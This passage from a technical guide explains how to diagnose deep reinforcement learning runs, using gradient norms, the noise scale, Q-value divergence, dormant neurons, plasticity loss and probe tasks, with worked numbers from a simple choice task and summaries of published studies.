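Training uses an estimate of the true gradient (the gradient of the loss over all possible data), averaged over a batch of B samples. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) starts from the facts that this estimate equals the true gradient on average and that its variance is proportional to 1/B.

The expected size of the logged norm follows in a few lines. Write the batch gradient as ĝ = G + e, where G is the true gradient and e is the error. Then

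‖ĝ‖² = ‖G‖² + 2(G · e) + ‖e‖²

The error averages zero, so the middle term vanishes on average. The last term averages the sum, over all weights, of the variance of each weight's error. If V is that sum for a single sample, a batch of B independent samples has V/B. So

average of ‖ĝ‖² = ‖G‖² + V/B

Only ‖G‖² indicates that a small change to the weights could reduce the loss. V/B is positive even when G is zero, so the measured norm stays above zero at a perfect solution and in a task with nothing to learn.

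The formula assumes independent samples, but steps from the same episode are usually correlated, so the noise shrinks more slowly than 1/B. Ilyas and colleagues point out that an update typically uses far fewer complete episodes than steps, and that the number of episodes falls during training. On tasks where better agents survive longer, the gradient could therefore become noisier as the agent improves.

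### One gradient step in the choice task

The policy with a single weight θ makes the problem visible. At θ = 0 it picks A and B with equal probability, and without a baseline the gradient estimate from one step is

ĝ = reward × 0.5 after A, or reward × (−0.5) after B

The true gradient is the average, 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.5) − 0.5 × (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.05. It is positive, so training tends to make A more likely. The average squared estimate is 0.25 × 1.26 = 0.315, so the root-mean-square gradient is 0.56.

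In the null version, the true gradient is 0. The average squared estimate is 0.25 × 1.25 = 0.3125, so the root-mean-square gradient is again 0.56. The table applies the formula to larger batches, with V = 0.3125 in both versions.

| Samples in the batch | Learnable version | Null version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 20 (one episode) | 0.135 | 0.125 |
| 500 | 0.056 | 0.025 |
| 5,000 | 0.051 | 0.008 |
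| True gradient | 0.05 | 0 |

With 500 samples, the average gradient has a standard error of √(0.3125/500) = 0.025, so 0.05 is two standard errors from zero. Averaging works because noisy gradients have both signs and cancel, whereas the norm discards the sign. It would take roughly 240,000 samples from each version to tell the two apart by their single-sample squared norms, 0.315 and 0.3125.

The norm also responds to changes that leave the true gradient at 0.05. A baseline of 0.5 reduces V to 0.25 and the single-sample gradient to 0.50, and cuts the 500 samples to 400. Adding 5 to every reward, with no baseline, raises the single-sample gradient to 2.8.

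### What a norm establishes

A layer with a gradient norm above zero is connected to the loss and receives at least some gradient. If the norm also stays within a steady range, the gradients aren't exploding. Both checks are useful for a new implementation, and they are the reason to log each layer separately. But the null version of the choice task also passes them.

A norm that is unusually small or large has several possible causes, which need different checks.

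| Norm | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Small | The agent has converged | Evaluation returns are high and steady |
| Small | The policy is almost deterministic | The top action's probability is close to 1 |
| Small | Many of the layer's units output zero for every input | Count these units |
| Small | Every episode in the batch earned the same reward | Log the spread of rewards within each batch |
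| Small | A bug removes some gradients | Compare gradients with TD errors, record by record |
| Large | Predictions are far from the real returns | Run a calibration check |
| Large | Rewards are noisy or large, or there is no baseline | Repeat with a bigger batch, then with a baseline |
| Large | The targets move quickly | Refresh the older copy less often |
| Large | The network amplifies gradients | Find the layer where the norm jumps |

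An almost deterministic policy has small gradients even if it is wrong. If the choice-task policy picks A with probability p, the true gradient is 0.2 × p × (1 − p). This is 0.0095 both at p = 0.95 and at p = 0.05, where the agent nearly always picks the worse action. The root-mean-square single-sample gradients are 0.24 and 0.25, respectively. A fall in the norm from 0.56 to about 0.25 therefore means that the policy has become more certain, but it could be certain of either action.

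Gradients can also vanish because the rewards don't vary. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, trained language models on maths problems that the starting model had failed 512 times each. In the standard method, the model attempts a problem several times, and each attempt's learning signal is its reward minus the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the signals are zero, so the gradient is zero whether or not the model has converged. With eight attempts, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, this happens 99.2% of the time.

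The loss-clipping bug that OpenAI describes makes the gradient norm smallest when the agent is most wrong. Suppose the clipping limit is 1 and a Q-value is too low by 3. Its TD errors then have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, so about 98% of them lie outside the range from −1 to 1, and those records have no gradient when the loss is clipped. If the Q-value is exactly right, only 32% of its records have no gradient, and the root-mean-square gradient is about four times larger. The correct version clips the multiplier δ to between −1 and 1 and keeps its sign, so records with large errors still push the prediction in the right direction.

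At the other extreme, a network's architecture can produce large gradients by itself. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Lang and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose last layers use hyperbolic geometry, a curved geometry suited to tree-like data. In one common form, the network's features must lie inside a ball, and part of the gradient grows in proportion to 1/(1 − c‖x‖²)², where x is the feature vector and c sets the curvature. With c = 1, increasing the length of x from 0.9 to 0.99 raises this factor from 28 to about 2,500.

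One study trained PPO agents on the ProcGen game BigFish with six seeds and recorded the gradient in the last layer before the hyperbolic ones. Agents without the study's stabilising changes had larger gradients, larger policy changes and lower returns. Using gradient size as a measure of learning would have ranked these agents in the wrong order.

### Estimating how much of the norm is noise

McCandlish and colleagues give a name, the gradient noise scale, to the ratio N = V/‖G‖². Substituting it into the formula above gives

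average of ‖ĝ‖² = ‖G‖² × (1 + N/B)

When the batch size equals N, half of the expected squared norm is noise. N is 0.3125/0.0025 = 125 in the choice task at equal probabilities, and infinite in the null version.

McCandlish and colleagues introduced the ratio to predict the largest useful batch size. Doubling a batch smaller than N nearly doubles the progress per update, while enlarging a batch already well above N mostly wastes computing power. They tested this by training image classifiers, language models and game-playing agents at many batch sizes. The noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten, even though that batch ranged from 20 samples for a small image model to millions for agents playing the video game Dota 2.

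"An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training" reports a gradient noise scale of at least 10 million observations for Dota 2 played by teams of five. At that scale, noise would make up over 90% of the expected squared gradient norm even in a batch of a million observations. The noise scale was lower for one-on-one matches, probably because players meet fewer kinds of situation. Across seven Atari games, patterns in the noise scale matched the intuition that Pong is much easier to learn than the others.

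The noise scale usually grew during training, and the largest useful batch often grew by a factor of ten or more. This is expected because the true gradient shrinks as the loss approaches a minimum while the noise remains. In the choice task, N rises from 125 at p = 0.5 to about 615 at p = 0.95. The gradient norm therefore becomes a less reliable sign of learning later in a successful run.

The noise scale takes little extra work to measure, because the norms at two batch sizes give two equations with two unknowns. For batch sizes b and B, with b smaller,

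‖G‖² = (B × average of ‖ĝ_B‖² − b × average of ‖ĝ_b‖²) / (B − b)

In the choice-task table, the average squared gradient norm is 0.018125 at batch size b = 20 and 0.003125 at B = 500. The formula gives (1.5625 − 0.3625)/480 = 0.0025, the square of 0.05. For the null version it gives 0. When several processors each compute a gradient on part of a batch, their separate gradients can be used as the smaller-batch gradients with almost no extra computation.

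A single pair of measurements is too noisy, and can even give a negative estimate of ‖G‖², so the averages have to cover many updates. McCandlish and colleagues warn that too small a learning rate inflates the noise scale. They also tried scaling the gradients as Adam does before measuring the noise, with mixed results. A large N is also ambiguous, because the true gradient is close to zero both when an agent has finished learning and when there is nothing to learn.

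### Agreement between independent estimates

Another way to look for a signal is to compute the gradient several times from separate batches, with the weights fixed, and check whether the estimates point the same way. The usual measure is the cosine similarity,

cos(g, h) = (g · h) / (‖g‖ × ‖h‖)

which is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. It ignores their length, so changes in the scale of the rewards don't affect it.

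For a policy with one weight, the cosine between two gradients is 1 if they have the same sign and −1 if they don't. In the learnable choice task, a 20-sample gradient is positive about 66% of the time, so the average cosine between two of them is 0.10. With 500 samples, the average is 0.91. In the null version, it is zero at any batch size. By comparison, the logged norms at 20 samples were 0.135 in the learnable task and 0.125 in the null version.

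In a network with many weights, the expected cosine is roughly 1/(1 + N/B) between two gradient estimates and 1/√(1 + N/B) between an estimate and the true gradient, where N is the noise scale and B is the batch size. If N is 99 times B, these are about 0.01 and 0.1.

Ilyas and colleagues applied the method to PPO and to TRPO, an earlier algorithm that limits policy changes more strictly, on Hopper, Walker2d and the simulated human body Humanoid. At several points in training they drew ten gradient estimates from the same policy, each from fresh experience, and averaged the cosine over all pairs. They repeated this with increasing numbers of samples. Standard implementations use about 2,000 per update. They also approximated the true gradient on Humanoid with ten million samples and compared the ten estimates with it.

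At 2,000 samples, the estimates agreed poorly with one another and with the approximate true gradient. Agreement was worse on Humanoid than on the easier tasks, and worse later in training. In some cases the average agreement was zero or negative. The same was true of the steps that the algorithms computed from the gradients. Yet the agents kept improving, and were still far from the highest possible reward.

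A weak but consistent signal can explain both findings. In the choice task with a baseline, the average update is only a tenth of its standard deviation, as calculated earlier. But over many updates, the average adds up in proportion to their number, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number. With a step size of 0.01, for example, 400 single-step updates from θ = 0 raise θ by about 0.2 on average, twice the standard deviation of about 0.1. The probability of A rises only from 50% to about 55%, so the true gradient hardly changes. Poor agreement between two ordinary batches is therefore not evidence that an agent has stopped learning, and the test needs larger batches for a result near zero to be informative.

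More accurate gradient estimates don't reliably go with better performance either. Schneider, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, used the same method to compare PPO agents that controlled simulated robots by setting joint torques, velocities or positions. At 20 checkpoints in each of ten runs, they compared PPO's 64-sample gradients with an approximation of the true gradient from ten million samples. On Reacher, a simulated robot arm, the agents that learned best had the worst gradient estimates. The same was true on a walking task for the first 700,000 steps, but after that the better agents had better estimates.

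They suggest that performance affects the gradient as well as the other way round, because the loss flattens near an optimum, where small errors can drastically change the gradient's direction. When they trained with 100,000 samples per estimate instead of 64, the agents didn't always do better.

They also split PPO's loss into its policy and critic parts and found that the critic's gradient estimates were significantly more accurate. An agreement score or norm for the combined loss can therefore look fine when the policy's gradient is mostly noise, so the two parts need to be logged separately.

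Even when gradient estimates agree closely, an update may not raise the return, because PPO and TRPO follow the gradient of a surrogate objective instead. The surrogate uses data from the current policy to estimate how much a changed policy would gain. Ilyas and colleagues plotted the surrogate and the real reward along the direction of each update. Early in training, the two rose together. Later, updates that raised the surrogate often lowered the real reward, and for PPO this persisted with far more samples than usual. In those cases, even an exact gradient of the surrogate would have led to a worse policy.

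### The norm of a running average

Freezing the weights to collect extra batches interrupts training. Setlur and colleagues used a measure that needs no extra data. At each update they blend the new gradient g into a running average for every weight, and do the same with its square:

m ← βm + (1 − β)g

v ← βv + (1 − β)g²

They then log ‖m‖, the norm of the average gradient, as the signal strength. Because they average before taking the norm, gradients that point in random directions mostly cancel. They compute the noise as the square root of the sum of v − m² over all the weights.

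How much of the noise cancels depends on β, which sets how many past updates count. With β = 0.9 the average reduces the noise about as much as a batch 19 times larger would, and with β = 0.99 about as much as one 199 times larger. In the choice task with 20-step batches, the expected value of ‖m‖ is about 0.058 in the learnable version and 0.029 in the null version for β = 0.9, and about 0.051 and 0.009 for β = 0.99. A longer average separates the two versions much better, but it mixes in gradients from policies the agent no longer follows. If the true gradient changes direction over those updates, the average will understate its size.

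Setlur and colleagues compared standard training with two ways of using correct solutions collected earlier by sampling the starting model many times. One method trained directly on these solutions, reweighted to account for the change in the model. The other, PrefixRL, gave the model the opening of a correct solution and trained it to finish the rest. PrefixRL had a higher ‖m‖ and less noise than either alternative, so leftover noise can't easily explain the higher norm. Direct training on old solutions had much noisier gradients and a sudden spike in ‖m‖, which the researchers took as a sign of instability.

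The stronger gradient is still evidence about the problems in the batch, and three quarters of PrefixRL's training problems came with part of the answer. The evidence that the model had learned comes from testing it on the original problems, without partial answers. For the same amount of computing, Llama 3.1 8B scored about 45 percentage points higher when trained with PrefixRL than with the strongest alternative.

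### Gradient norms as evidence in two studies

In *VQC-Based Reinforcement Learning with Data Re-uploading*, Coelho, Sequeira and Santos (2024) replaced the neural network in deep Q-learning with a simulated quantum circuit that has adjustable parameters. The gradients of such circuits often shrink exponentially as the circuits grow, so the researchers wanted to know whether theirs could still train. They averaged the gradient norm over ten agents at each training step and smoothed the result over 100 steps.

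On CartPole the norm rose, peaked and began to fall after about 10,000 updates. The researchers noted that it grew when the agents had the most to learn and fell when they should have been settling on a policy. On Acrobot the norm rose throughout training, and they thought this might be because the agents never reached a consistently high return. If a falling norm fits successful learning and a rising norm fits unfinished learning, almost any curve could be taken as evidence that the agent is learning.

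Their next experiment points to a different cause, because the size of the gradient followed the movement of the targets. They changed how often the agents refreshed the older copy of the network, and less frequent refreshes made the loss and the gradients smaller and steadier. On CartPole, with a refresh every 2,500 steps, the loss peaked at each refresh and dropped in between. Agents with no older copy had large gradients but performed as well as or better than those with moderate refresh intervals, so agents with quite different norms learned equally well.

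Coelho and colleagues also left some versions of the circuit out of the gradient measurements because they played no better than random guessing. These would have been the most informative comparison. If the failed agents' norms had risen too, the rise couldn't have been a sign of learning. The plotted variance can't replace this comparison, because it measures how much the norm differed between agents, not how noisy each agent's gradient was.

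The study's claim that the gradients didn't vanish as the circuits grew is better supported, because a norm can be evidence for that kind of claim. Even so, the gradient depends on the product of the TD error and ∇Q, so a large TD error can make up for a small ∇Q. When the researchers trained similar circuits to classify fixed data, the gradients behaved differently, and the researchers concluded that moving targets contributed to the large gradients in Q-learning.

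Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, used the norm more cautiously. They trained a language model with 0.8 billion weights to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, using three rewards and three seeds for each. One reward was 1 for an exactly correct answer and 0 otherwise. The other two gave partial credit for overlapping words. The untrained model answered 9.2% of held-out questions exactly correctly. After up to 180 training steps, the best checkpoints averaged 27.1% with the exact-match reward, and 30.5% and 30.7% with the two partial-credit rewards.

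The exact-match runs had the lowest gradient norm at every seed. The researchers suggest that the signal was too sparse. Their method compares five attempts at each question, and a question contributes nothing to the gradient when all five get the same score. Early in training, about 4.5% of answers were exactly right. If every question were equally hard, all five attempts would fail about 79% of the time (0.955⁵). Differences in difficulty would raise that share.

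This arithmetic makes a low norm unsurprising, but it doesn't show that a higher norm reflects better information. The method divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, so rewards of 0.30 and 0.31 produce signals as large as rewards of 0 and 1. Partial credit would therefore raise the norm even if the differences between answers were meaningless, as they are with random rewards. A direct test needed the spread of rewards within each group, which the researchers didn't log.

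Jayadas and colleagues say that the low norm isn't decisive, since other differences between the rewards could have caused it. They use the norms mainly to rule out divergence as the reason the exact-match runs failed, which is sound because the norms stayed bounded in all nine runs. Their evidence that the model had learned was its score on held-out questions, which rose well above the untrained model's in every run.

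## Recognising unstable training and networks that no longer learn

Unstable training produces rising curves that are easy to mistake for learning. A network that has lost the ability to learn produces a flat curve, which looks the same as the curve of an agent that has finished learning or faces a task that is too hard.

### How instability passes for learning

Suppose an agent in the choice task learns to take A at every step, loses this policy after a bad update and then relearns it. Its average return rises from 10 to 12, drops to 8 and climbs back to 12. A plot that starts at the collapse shows a rise of 4 points, twice the gap between random and perfect play, but the agent is no better than it was before the collapse. A recovery is progress only if the return passes its earlier peak, so the plot has to cover the whole run.

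If the true return of an oscillating run swings steadily between 8 and 12, it is rising half the time. Someone who stops the run at a high point, or extends it only while the last stretch looks promising, gets a plot that ends on a rise. Fixing the length of the run in advance prevents this.

When a network's predictions diverge, the TD errors become very large, and so do the loss and the gradients. Treating a large gradient norm as a sign of learning would therefore make diverging runs look the most successful.

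### Why Q-values can diverge

Three ingredients of deep Q-learning can make Q-values diverge when they occur together, a combination known as the deadly triad:

- Bootstrapping: the training targets contain the network's own predictions.
- Function approximation: all states share the same weights, so an update for one state changes the predictions for others.
- Off-policy data: the network trains on data from a different policy than the one whose value it is estimating.

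*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with an example that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published in 1997. The example has two states, every reward is 0, and the network has a single weight w. It predicts w for the first state and 2w for the second, so the correct weight is 0.

Suppose w starts at 1, γ is 0.99 and training uses only records of the step from the first state to the second. The target is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w and the prediction is w, so the TD error is 0.98w. Each update raises w to reduce this error, but it raises the second state's prediction twice as much as the first's, so the target rises faster than the prediction and the error grows. If each update increases w by a tenth of the TD error, w grows by 9.8% every time. After 100 updates, w is about 11,500 and the gradient has grown from about 2 to about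 22,500, even though the task never gives any reward.

Removing any one ingredient stops the growth:

- With actual returns as targets, the target is 0 and w shrinks.
- With a separate number for each state, raising the first prediction leaves the second where it was.
- With on-policy data, the network also trains on the second state, several times for each visit to the first, and those updates pull w back down.

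Training on both states equally often does not prevent divergence if γ is large. Taking the targets from an older copy of the network only slows the divergence. But when van Hasselt and colleagues added one more parameter to the network, the predictions rose sharply at first and then settled on the correct value of 0.

### How often it happens in practice

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that Q-learning's convergence guarantees hold for tables of values and do not automatically carry over to neural networks. To find out how much this matters, van Hasselt and colleagues trained 336 variants of deep Q-learning on 57 Atari games, three times each, for about 20 million frames per run. True Q-values could not go beyond ±100, for the reason given earlier, so they counted a run as "soft divergence" if any prediction did.

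Predictions became impossible in 61% of the runs that used plain Q-learning, which takes its targets from the network being trained. Predictions did not grow without bound in any run. Many passed a million and then fell back below 100, as in the two-state example with the extra number. Runs that took their targets from an older copy of the network were the most stable. Double DQN, which does this and also reduces overestimation, had impossible predictions in about 10% of its runs.

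The researchers then varied the strength of each ingredient. They weakened bootstrapping by adding up ten real rewards before using a prediction, changed the size of the network, and made the data more off-policy by replaying records with large TD errors more often. For plain Q-learning, the shares of runs with impossible predictions were:

| Ingredient | Setting | Share | Setting | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
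| Bootstrapping | After 10 steps | 21% | After 1 step | 94% |
| Function approximation | Small network | 53% | Larger network | 67% |
| Off-policy data | Uniform replay | 52% | Strongly prioritised replay | 77% |

The researchers had expected a bigger network to behave more like a lookup table, so the result for network size surprised them. The bigger networks made more extreme predictions, but they also scored higher.

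Runs that predicted Q-values outside the possible range usually played worse, but some with Q-values around 1,000 played reasonably well, probably because the network still ranked the actions correctly. A spike in Q-values is therefore a reason to look at the episode returns, but it does not prove that the run has failed. A prediction that falls from a million to 50 does not show that the agent is learning either. The new value is within the possible range, but its calibration still needs to be checked against the discounted returns the agent actually gets.

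*Learning to Play* (2026), another textbook, concludes that on-policy learning is the safer choice for convergence. Learning on-policy removes one of the three ingredients but doesn't guarantee stable training. Some instabilities can occur without bootstrapping, and some affect on-policy methods such as PPO.

### A good policy that worsens on its own data

An agent can lose a good policy by training on data that the same policy produced. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) showed this in the "forked tandem" experiment in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a Double DQN agent on an Atari game for part of its usual training time, then split it into two copies with identical weights. One copy kept playing with its weights frozen, while the other continued training on the frozen copy's data instead of its own.

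The learner's scores decayed rapidly in all but the easiest games, even though it started with a good policy and its data came from that policy. The decline was slower when the researchers instead froze the store of past records, which contained data from many slightly different policies.

The policy collapsed because the network got the values wrong for actions that rarely appeared in the data. The deadly triad doesn't explain the collapse. It still happened when the targets estimated the value of the frozen policy, without taking a maximum, and when the targets were actual returns, which removes bootstrapping altogether. In both cases, the learner's errors were small on the states and actions the frozen copy supplied.

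Such an error can go unnoticed in the choice task. A frozen agent that prefers A and explores with ε = 0.01 takes B once in 200 steps on average. Suppose the learner's Q-value for B at step 20 drifts from 0.4 to 0.7, above A's 0.6. The average squared error at that step rises by 0.3²/200 = 0.00045. Reward noise contributes 1, so the loss curve looks unchanged, but the greedy policy now picks B there. The same drift at every step would cut the return from 12 to 8.

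An agent that acted on its own mistake would take B, collect rewards averaging 0.4 and correct the estimate. Ostrovski and colleagues tested this by letting two agents collect data separately while one of them trained on a mixture of both agents' data. When 10–20% of the mixture was its own data, the gap between the agents shrank substantially, and at 50% it vanished. Extra updates on the other agent's data made the learner worse, so they rejected insufficient training as the explanation. Schaul and colleagues suggest that policy churn may be part of the mechanism.

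In a frozen-agent control, if the frozen copy outscores the agent that kept training, the training made the agent worse, even if the loss fell.

### Training batches that cycle

*Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* describes cycles in training data that arise because the parallel copies of the environment move through their episodes together, a few steps per update. One batch contains only the first steps of episodes, the next only the steps that follow, and so on until every copy resets and the cycle repeats.

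If each copy of the choice task plays five steps between updates, the first batch holds steps 1 to 5, the fourth holds steps 16 to 20, and the fifth starts again at step 1. Under a random policy, the rewards still to come average 9.0 in the first batch, 6.5, 4.0 and 1.5 in the next three, and 9.0 again in the fifth. A perfect critic's average prediction follows the same cycle, though the policy never changes. In a longer task the cycle takes longer, and a plot that covers only part of it shows a trend.

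The cycle can also damage learning. In the paper's test environment, episodes lasted 200 steps and each copy collected five steps per update, so the cycle repeated every 40 updates. The agent's accuracy was erratic and dipped periodically, but it rose quickly and stayed high when the copies started at different points in the episode.

PPO was also trained to stack cubes with a simulated robot arm, in 100-step episodes with three seeds per setting. With eight steps per update, agents needed 35.8 million steps to reach 75% success when the copies reset together and 16.2 million when they were staggered. With 16 steps per update, the figures were 18.5 and 17.2 million, and with 64 or more there was no difference. Staggering also made little difference on a humanoid walking task, probably because the robot falls at unpredictable times, so the copies stop resetting together anyway.

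If the jagged pattern repeats every time the copies finish a full episode, the resets are probably the cause, and staggering the copies should remove the pattern.

### Networks that can no longer learn

Stable predictions and a flat return curve may mean that the agent has converged, or that its network no longer learns from its errors. Most agents use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU unit whose input is negative for every state always outputs zero, so its incoming weights receive no gradient.

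Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define a score for each neuron (unit) by comparing it with the rest of its layer:

score = average size of the neuron's output / mean of that quantity over the layer

A neuron's score is its average absolute output divided by the mean of that value across its layer, and the neuron is τ-dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ. If four neurons have average absolute outputs of 2.0, 1.5, 0.5 and 0, the layer's mean is 1, so the scores are the same four numbers. With τ = 0.1, only the last neuron is dormant.

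In one study, the share of dormant neurons rose steadily while deep Q-learning agents trained on Atari games. To find the cause, the researchers trained image classifiers with fixed labels and with labels reshuffled during training. The number of dormant neurons fell with fixed labels and rose with reshuffled ones. The number also fell when reinforcement-learning networks trained on fixed random targets. They concluded that moving targets were the main source of dormant neurons. More updates per step of experience also produced more dormant neurons.

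Dormant neurons mostly stayed dormant, and removing them during training didn't change the agents' scores. The return curve can't show the problem at this stage because the agent isn't using those neurons. The harm appears when the agent has to learn something new. In one experiment, a network with many dormant neurons and a freshly initialised network were both trained to copy the outputs of a strong agent. The fresh network improved continuously, while the older one got worse.

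This declining ability to learn from new data is called plasticity loss. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained the agent Rainbow on a repeating sequence of Atari games, with 20 million frames per game, and kept its weights and stored data throughout. Each time it returned to a game, the agent usually learned more slowly and finished with a worse policy, and eventually it showed no improvement.

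One experiment compared an agent that switched between games with one that played only Alien for the same number of frames. By the tenth visit to Alien, the switching agent's weights changed only 20% as much as on its first visit, while the other agent's weights still changed 75% as much. The loss fell for the agent that stayed on Alien, as expected from successful learning, but grew large for the one that switched. Small weight changes alongside a high loss suggest that the network can't learn, rather than that it has finished learning.

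Abbas and colleagues also found that the gradients shrank. The number of non-zero derivatives (the ℓ0 norm) and the sum of their absolute values (ℓ1) fell almost to zero. The ordinary norm (ℓ2) fell much less, probably because squaring gives a few large derivatives most of the weight.

For example, a layer with 10,000 derivatives of 0.01 has an L2 norm of 1. If 9,900 of them become zero and the other 100 grow to 0.1, the norm is still 1, although 99% of the weights no longer receive a gradient. The sum of absolute values falls from 100 to 10. Logging the share of non-zero derivatives alongside the norm would show the drop from 100% to 1%.

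By the end of training, fewer than 1% of the units in the affected layers produced a non-zero output. Replacing each ReLU with two, one applied to the input and one to its negative, keeps one of them active for any input except zero. On later visits, agents with this change matched or beat their first-visit scores in all five games of one sequence, though they still forgot each game between visits.

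Each experiment took more than a month, so there were only five runs per setting, and the researchers warn that they can't show such failures always occur. Less drastic task changes, between versions of the same game, caused clear plasticity loss in Breakout but not in Freeway.

Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that on-policy agents also lost plasticity throughout their experiments when the environment changed during training. Several remedies from other settings failed, and some were worse than doing nothing.

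### Gradients that fade with depth

Backpropagation computes gradients backwards from the output, multiplying by a factor at each layer. If each layer passes on half of the gradient, a layer ten steps from the output receives about a thousandth of it. Designers of image classifiers largely avoid this problem, but it returns when the targets change during training.

In *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues separated the effects of depth and moving targets by training image classifiers of three depths and three widths. With fixed labels, gradient norms were stable at every size. When they periodically reshuffled the labels, the norms shrank with increasing depth and width, and the deep networks never recovered their accuracy.

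They then trained agents with the same nine network shapes, from 2.4 million to 80 million weights, on two Atari games with three seeds each. The algorithm was PQN, a recent variant of deep Q-learning that doesn't need an older copy of the network or a store of past records. Only the shallow networks achieved high returns. In the deeper ones, returns and gradient norms collapsed together, and more neurons were dormant. Deep Q-learning and Rainbow agents showed the same pattern.

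A correlation like this can't show which collapse caused the other, so the researchers tried to restore the gradients with two changes. One connected the image-processing layers directly to every later layer, giving the gradient a shortcut. The other replaced the optimiser with one that takes the curvature of the loss into account. Each on its own kept deep networks trainable. Together they beat the standard agent in 90% of 57 Atari games, with a median improvement of 83%. Applied to PPO, the same changes beat the standard version in 84% of games, with a median improvement of 31%.

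The interventions strengthen the evidence that fading gradients were limiting the deep networks. However, both interventions also change training in other ways, and shallow networks improved too. The new optimiser took 7 hours 42 minutes to train the largest network, compared with 1 hour 27 minutes for the old one.

### Why outputs can miss inactive neurons

Counting dormant neurons works well in plain networks of ReLU units, but newer architectures break the link between a neuron's output and its ability to learn. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, give three reasons:

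- Networks with parallel branches add the branches together before the activation function, so the combined output hides what each neuron contributed.
- Other activation functions don't have a clear "off" state. A Leaky ReLU unit, for instance, still learns when its input is negative.
- Normalisation layers rescale outputs across a whole layer, so a neuron's output no longer reflects its own weights.

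The size of a unit's activation can overstate or understate its ability to learn. For example, a tanh unit stuck at an output of 0.999 has a large activation, but its derivative is 1 − 0.999² ≈ 0.002, so it passes back almost no gradient.

Their alternative, GraMa, keeps the formula for the dormancy score but uses the size of each neuron's gradient instead of the size of its output. In a plain ReLU network, any neuron that always outputs zero scores zero on both measures. The researchers tested both on a network with branches and normalisation that controlled a simulated walking dog. When they used outputs to decide which neurons to reinitialise, they missed many that had lost the ability to learn and reset many that were still learning. Removing the neurons GraMa flagged had little effect on performance, which suggests they were inactive. None of 1,000 flagged neurons recovered later in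 training.

Reinitialising the neurons that GraMa identified also improved returns on four hard control tasks, with four seeds each, while the output-based method performed poorly. The evidence covers only three kinds of architecture. With tanh units, the share of inactive neurons kept rising despite resetting these neurons, for reasons the researchers did not determine.

Both scores measure a neuron relative to its own layer, so they miss changes that scale the whole layer equally. If every gradient in a layer shrinks a thousandfold, the layer's GraMa scores stay the same. GraMa can find individual neurons whose gradients are small for their layer, but the layer's gradient norm is still needed to detect a decline across the whole layer.

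### Working through a flat or jagged run

Start with the checks that need only the existing logs. For code that has never worked, run the probe environments in step 4 first.

1. **Per-layer gradient norms.** Read them before clipping, with the share of non-zero derivatives and the loss. Norms near zero in the early layers alongside a high loss suggest fading gradients or dormant neurons. Norms that grow along with the loss suggest divergence.
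2. **Q-value scale.** Compare the largest absolute Q-value with the largest possible return. In the choice task, a prediction far above 12 is wrong. If the predictions are too large, try an older copy of the network for the targets, or more real rewards before each prediction.
3. **Action entropy.** This measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, as −Σ p × ln p over the actions. With two actions it is 0.69 when both are equally likely, 0.20 at 95% and 5%, and 0 when the agent always picks the same one. Entropy that stays at its maximum means the policy is still random. Entropy that drops to zero while returns are poor means the agent has settled on a bad choice and stopped exploring. In the choice task the best policy also has zero entropy, so the number needs the returns beside it. For a Q-learning agent, use the frequencies of its top-rated actions across many states.
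4. **Probe environments.** These are tiny tasks with known answers, which a working agent solves in minutes at most. Each one adds a single difficulty, so the first failure narrows down where the bug is.

| Probe | Correct result | What a failure points to |
|---|---|---|
| One step, one action, reward always 1 | Predicted value of 1 | The loss or the optimiser |
| One step, two possible observations, reward 1 after one and −1 after the other | Predictions of 1 and −1 | The path from observation to output |
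| Two steps, one action, reward of 1 at the end, γ = 0.99 | 0.99 at the first step, 1 at the second | The targets, discounting or end of episode |
| One step, two actions, rewards of 1 and −1 | Always the first action | Action selection or the policy update |
| One step, two observations, reward only if the action matches | The matching action each time | Observations and actions stored out of order |

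A wrong prediction on a probe task can identify the bug that caused it. In the two-step probe, if the code ignores the end of the episode and treats the start of the next one as the following state, the target for the last prediction becomes 1 plus 0.99 × 0.99 times the prediction itself. The prediction then climbs towards 1/(1 − 0.9801) ≈ 50 instead of stopping at 1. On a larger task, the same bug would cause a rise in Q-values that looks healthy.

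The choice task can be the final probe, first without reward noise and then with it. An agent that passes every probe but whose returns stay flat on the real task may still have a bug that the probes don't test, such as faulty image processing. Running a trusted implementation on the same environment helps distinguish such a bug from a hard task. If the trusted implementation learns, the fault is in the new code or its settings. If its returns also stay flat, the task is probably hard for this kind of algorithm, and more exploration or a more informative reward is more likely to help than more debugging.

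When a run learns well and then stalls, its network may have lost plasticity, the ability to keep learning. Probes that start from fresh weights can't detect this. One test, used by Sokar and colleagues, is to train a copy of the stalled network and a fresh network on the same fixed targets. If the fresh network fits them much better, the old one has lost plasticity, and fixing the reward or exploring more won't help until some of its neurons are reinitialised.

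## Testing whether the reward caused the improvement

A stable run can beat every reference policy for reasons unrelated to the reward. The frozen-agent control shows whether further training raised the returns, but not whether the reward caused the increase, because training also changes an agent in ways that don't depend on which actions earned more reward. Noisy updates push the policy in random directions, some algorithms favour actions that were already likely, and a network may start to use a skill it had before the run began.

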